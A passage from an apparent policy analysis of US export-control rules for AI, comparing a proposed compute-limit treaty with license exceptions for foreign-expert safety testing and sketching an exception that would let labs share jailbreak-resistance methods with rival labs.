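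The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Because better methods could make models more capable without more computing power, the treaty would also restrict research that advances toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

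The treaty has something in common with a safety exception, because the two governments would have to share a good deal of verification technology to make it work. Inspections could also leak sensitive information, a risk acknowledged in the proposal. But the two approaches differ on a method that makes models both safer and more capable. An exception would determine whether the California lab may give the method to Beijing, while the treaty might forbid the lab from developing it at all.

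The proposed research limits are meant to be narrow, but officials would still have to separate safety research from work on capability. Drafters of an exception would face the same difficulty, but a mistake under the treaty could stop useful safety research everywhere. The treaty is also unlikely to be adopted soon, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist.

### Proposals for testing with foreign experts

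Bloomfield and colleagues make the more modest proposal that BIS create a license exception for tests of dangerous biological capabilities, and that the State Department create a matching exemption from the arms rules. Approved organizations could then work with foreign specialists without applying for a license each time. The organizations would have to screen their staff, follow biosecurity procedures, keep records and accept periodic audits.

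The proposal also calls for guidance and for faster license decisions with guaranteed response times. It recommends similar treatment for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which labs usually run at the same time. OpenAI made a similar request in October 2025, asking for general authorizations so that companies could run all these tests without individual licenses.

Some permissions of this kind already exist. BIS can issue a license that covers repeated transfers over several years. A license exception called GOV allows some exports to foreign government agencies that work with the United States or its allies on biodefense or counterproliferation. GOV might help a foreign safety institute, but only if its work met the conditions.

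The proposed exception would solve a problem for American labs and their allies, but it would not cover the Beijing lab, because one suggested condition limits it to people from low-risk countries. That limit is sensible for tests that contain weapons knowledge. If the answer key explains how to produce a pathogen, the danger of giving it to a rival probably outweighs the benefit of a better test.

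### Drafting an exception that includes rivals

An exception for sharing safety methods with rivals would have to be narrower about what people may share. It could borrow most of its clauses from existing rules:

1. **Activities.** The exception covers named protective tasks, such as blocking dangerous requests, repairing a reported flaw or detecting misuse.
2. **Items.** It covers EAR99 software and technology, but not the weights of general-purpose models, chip technology or controlled weapons knowledge.
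3. **Capability.** It leaves out any detail that is peculiarly responsible for a model's performance on other tasks. BIS already uses this idea to decide which technology is "required" for a controlled product.
4. **Recipients.** A civilian lab may qualify even if it is on the Entity List, but a military or weapons body may not. The recipient promises in writing not to pass the material on.
5. **Notice.** The exporter tells BIS in advance. In an emergency, it may go ahead after 48 hours unless BIS objects. In other cases, BIS has 30 days to object.
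6. **Records.** The exporter keeps a copy of everything it sends, so that BIS can check how people use the exception.

The safety exception should be a license exception rather than an exclusion from the EAR, because BIS can require records only for items that remain subject to the EAR. Its text would have to override the general rule that license exceptions are unavailable for listed organizations. An advisory opinion would not be enough, since it can explain a license requirement but can't remove one. If Treasury had also blocked the recipient, the lab would need Treasury's permission too, perhaps through a general license like the one it issued for scholarly publishing in 2004.

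Suppose the California lab wants to send the Beijing lab unpublished training examples that teach a model to resist a new jailbreak about nerve agents. The examples contain the dangerous requests and the refusals but no working instructions. The exception would probably cover them, because they serve a named protective purpose and add little to the model's other abilities.

The exception would not cover the unpublished mix of examples that stops a model from refusing harmless questions. The mix makes the model more useful but no safer, so the lab would still need a license. A transcript that explains how to produce a listed toxin would also fall outside the exception, even if the lab sent it only to prove that a jailbreak worked.

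Few companies would use such a rule often, because most don't want to give unpublished work to a rival. BIS could start smaller, by confirming in writing that the standards exclusion covers work on AI safety standards and by adopting the 48-hour procedure for emergencies. A broader exception would be worth its risks only if labs could show they were still holding back useful help.
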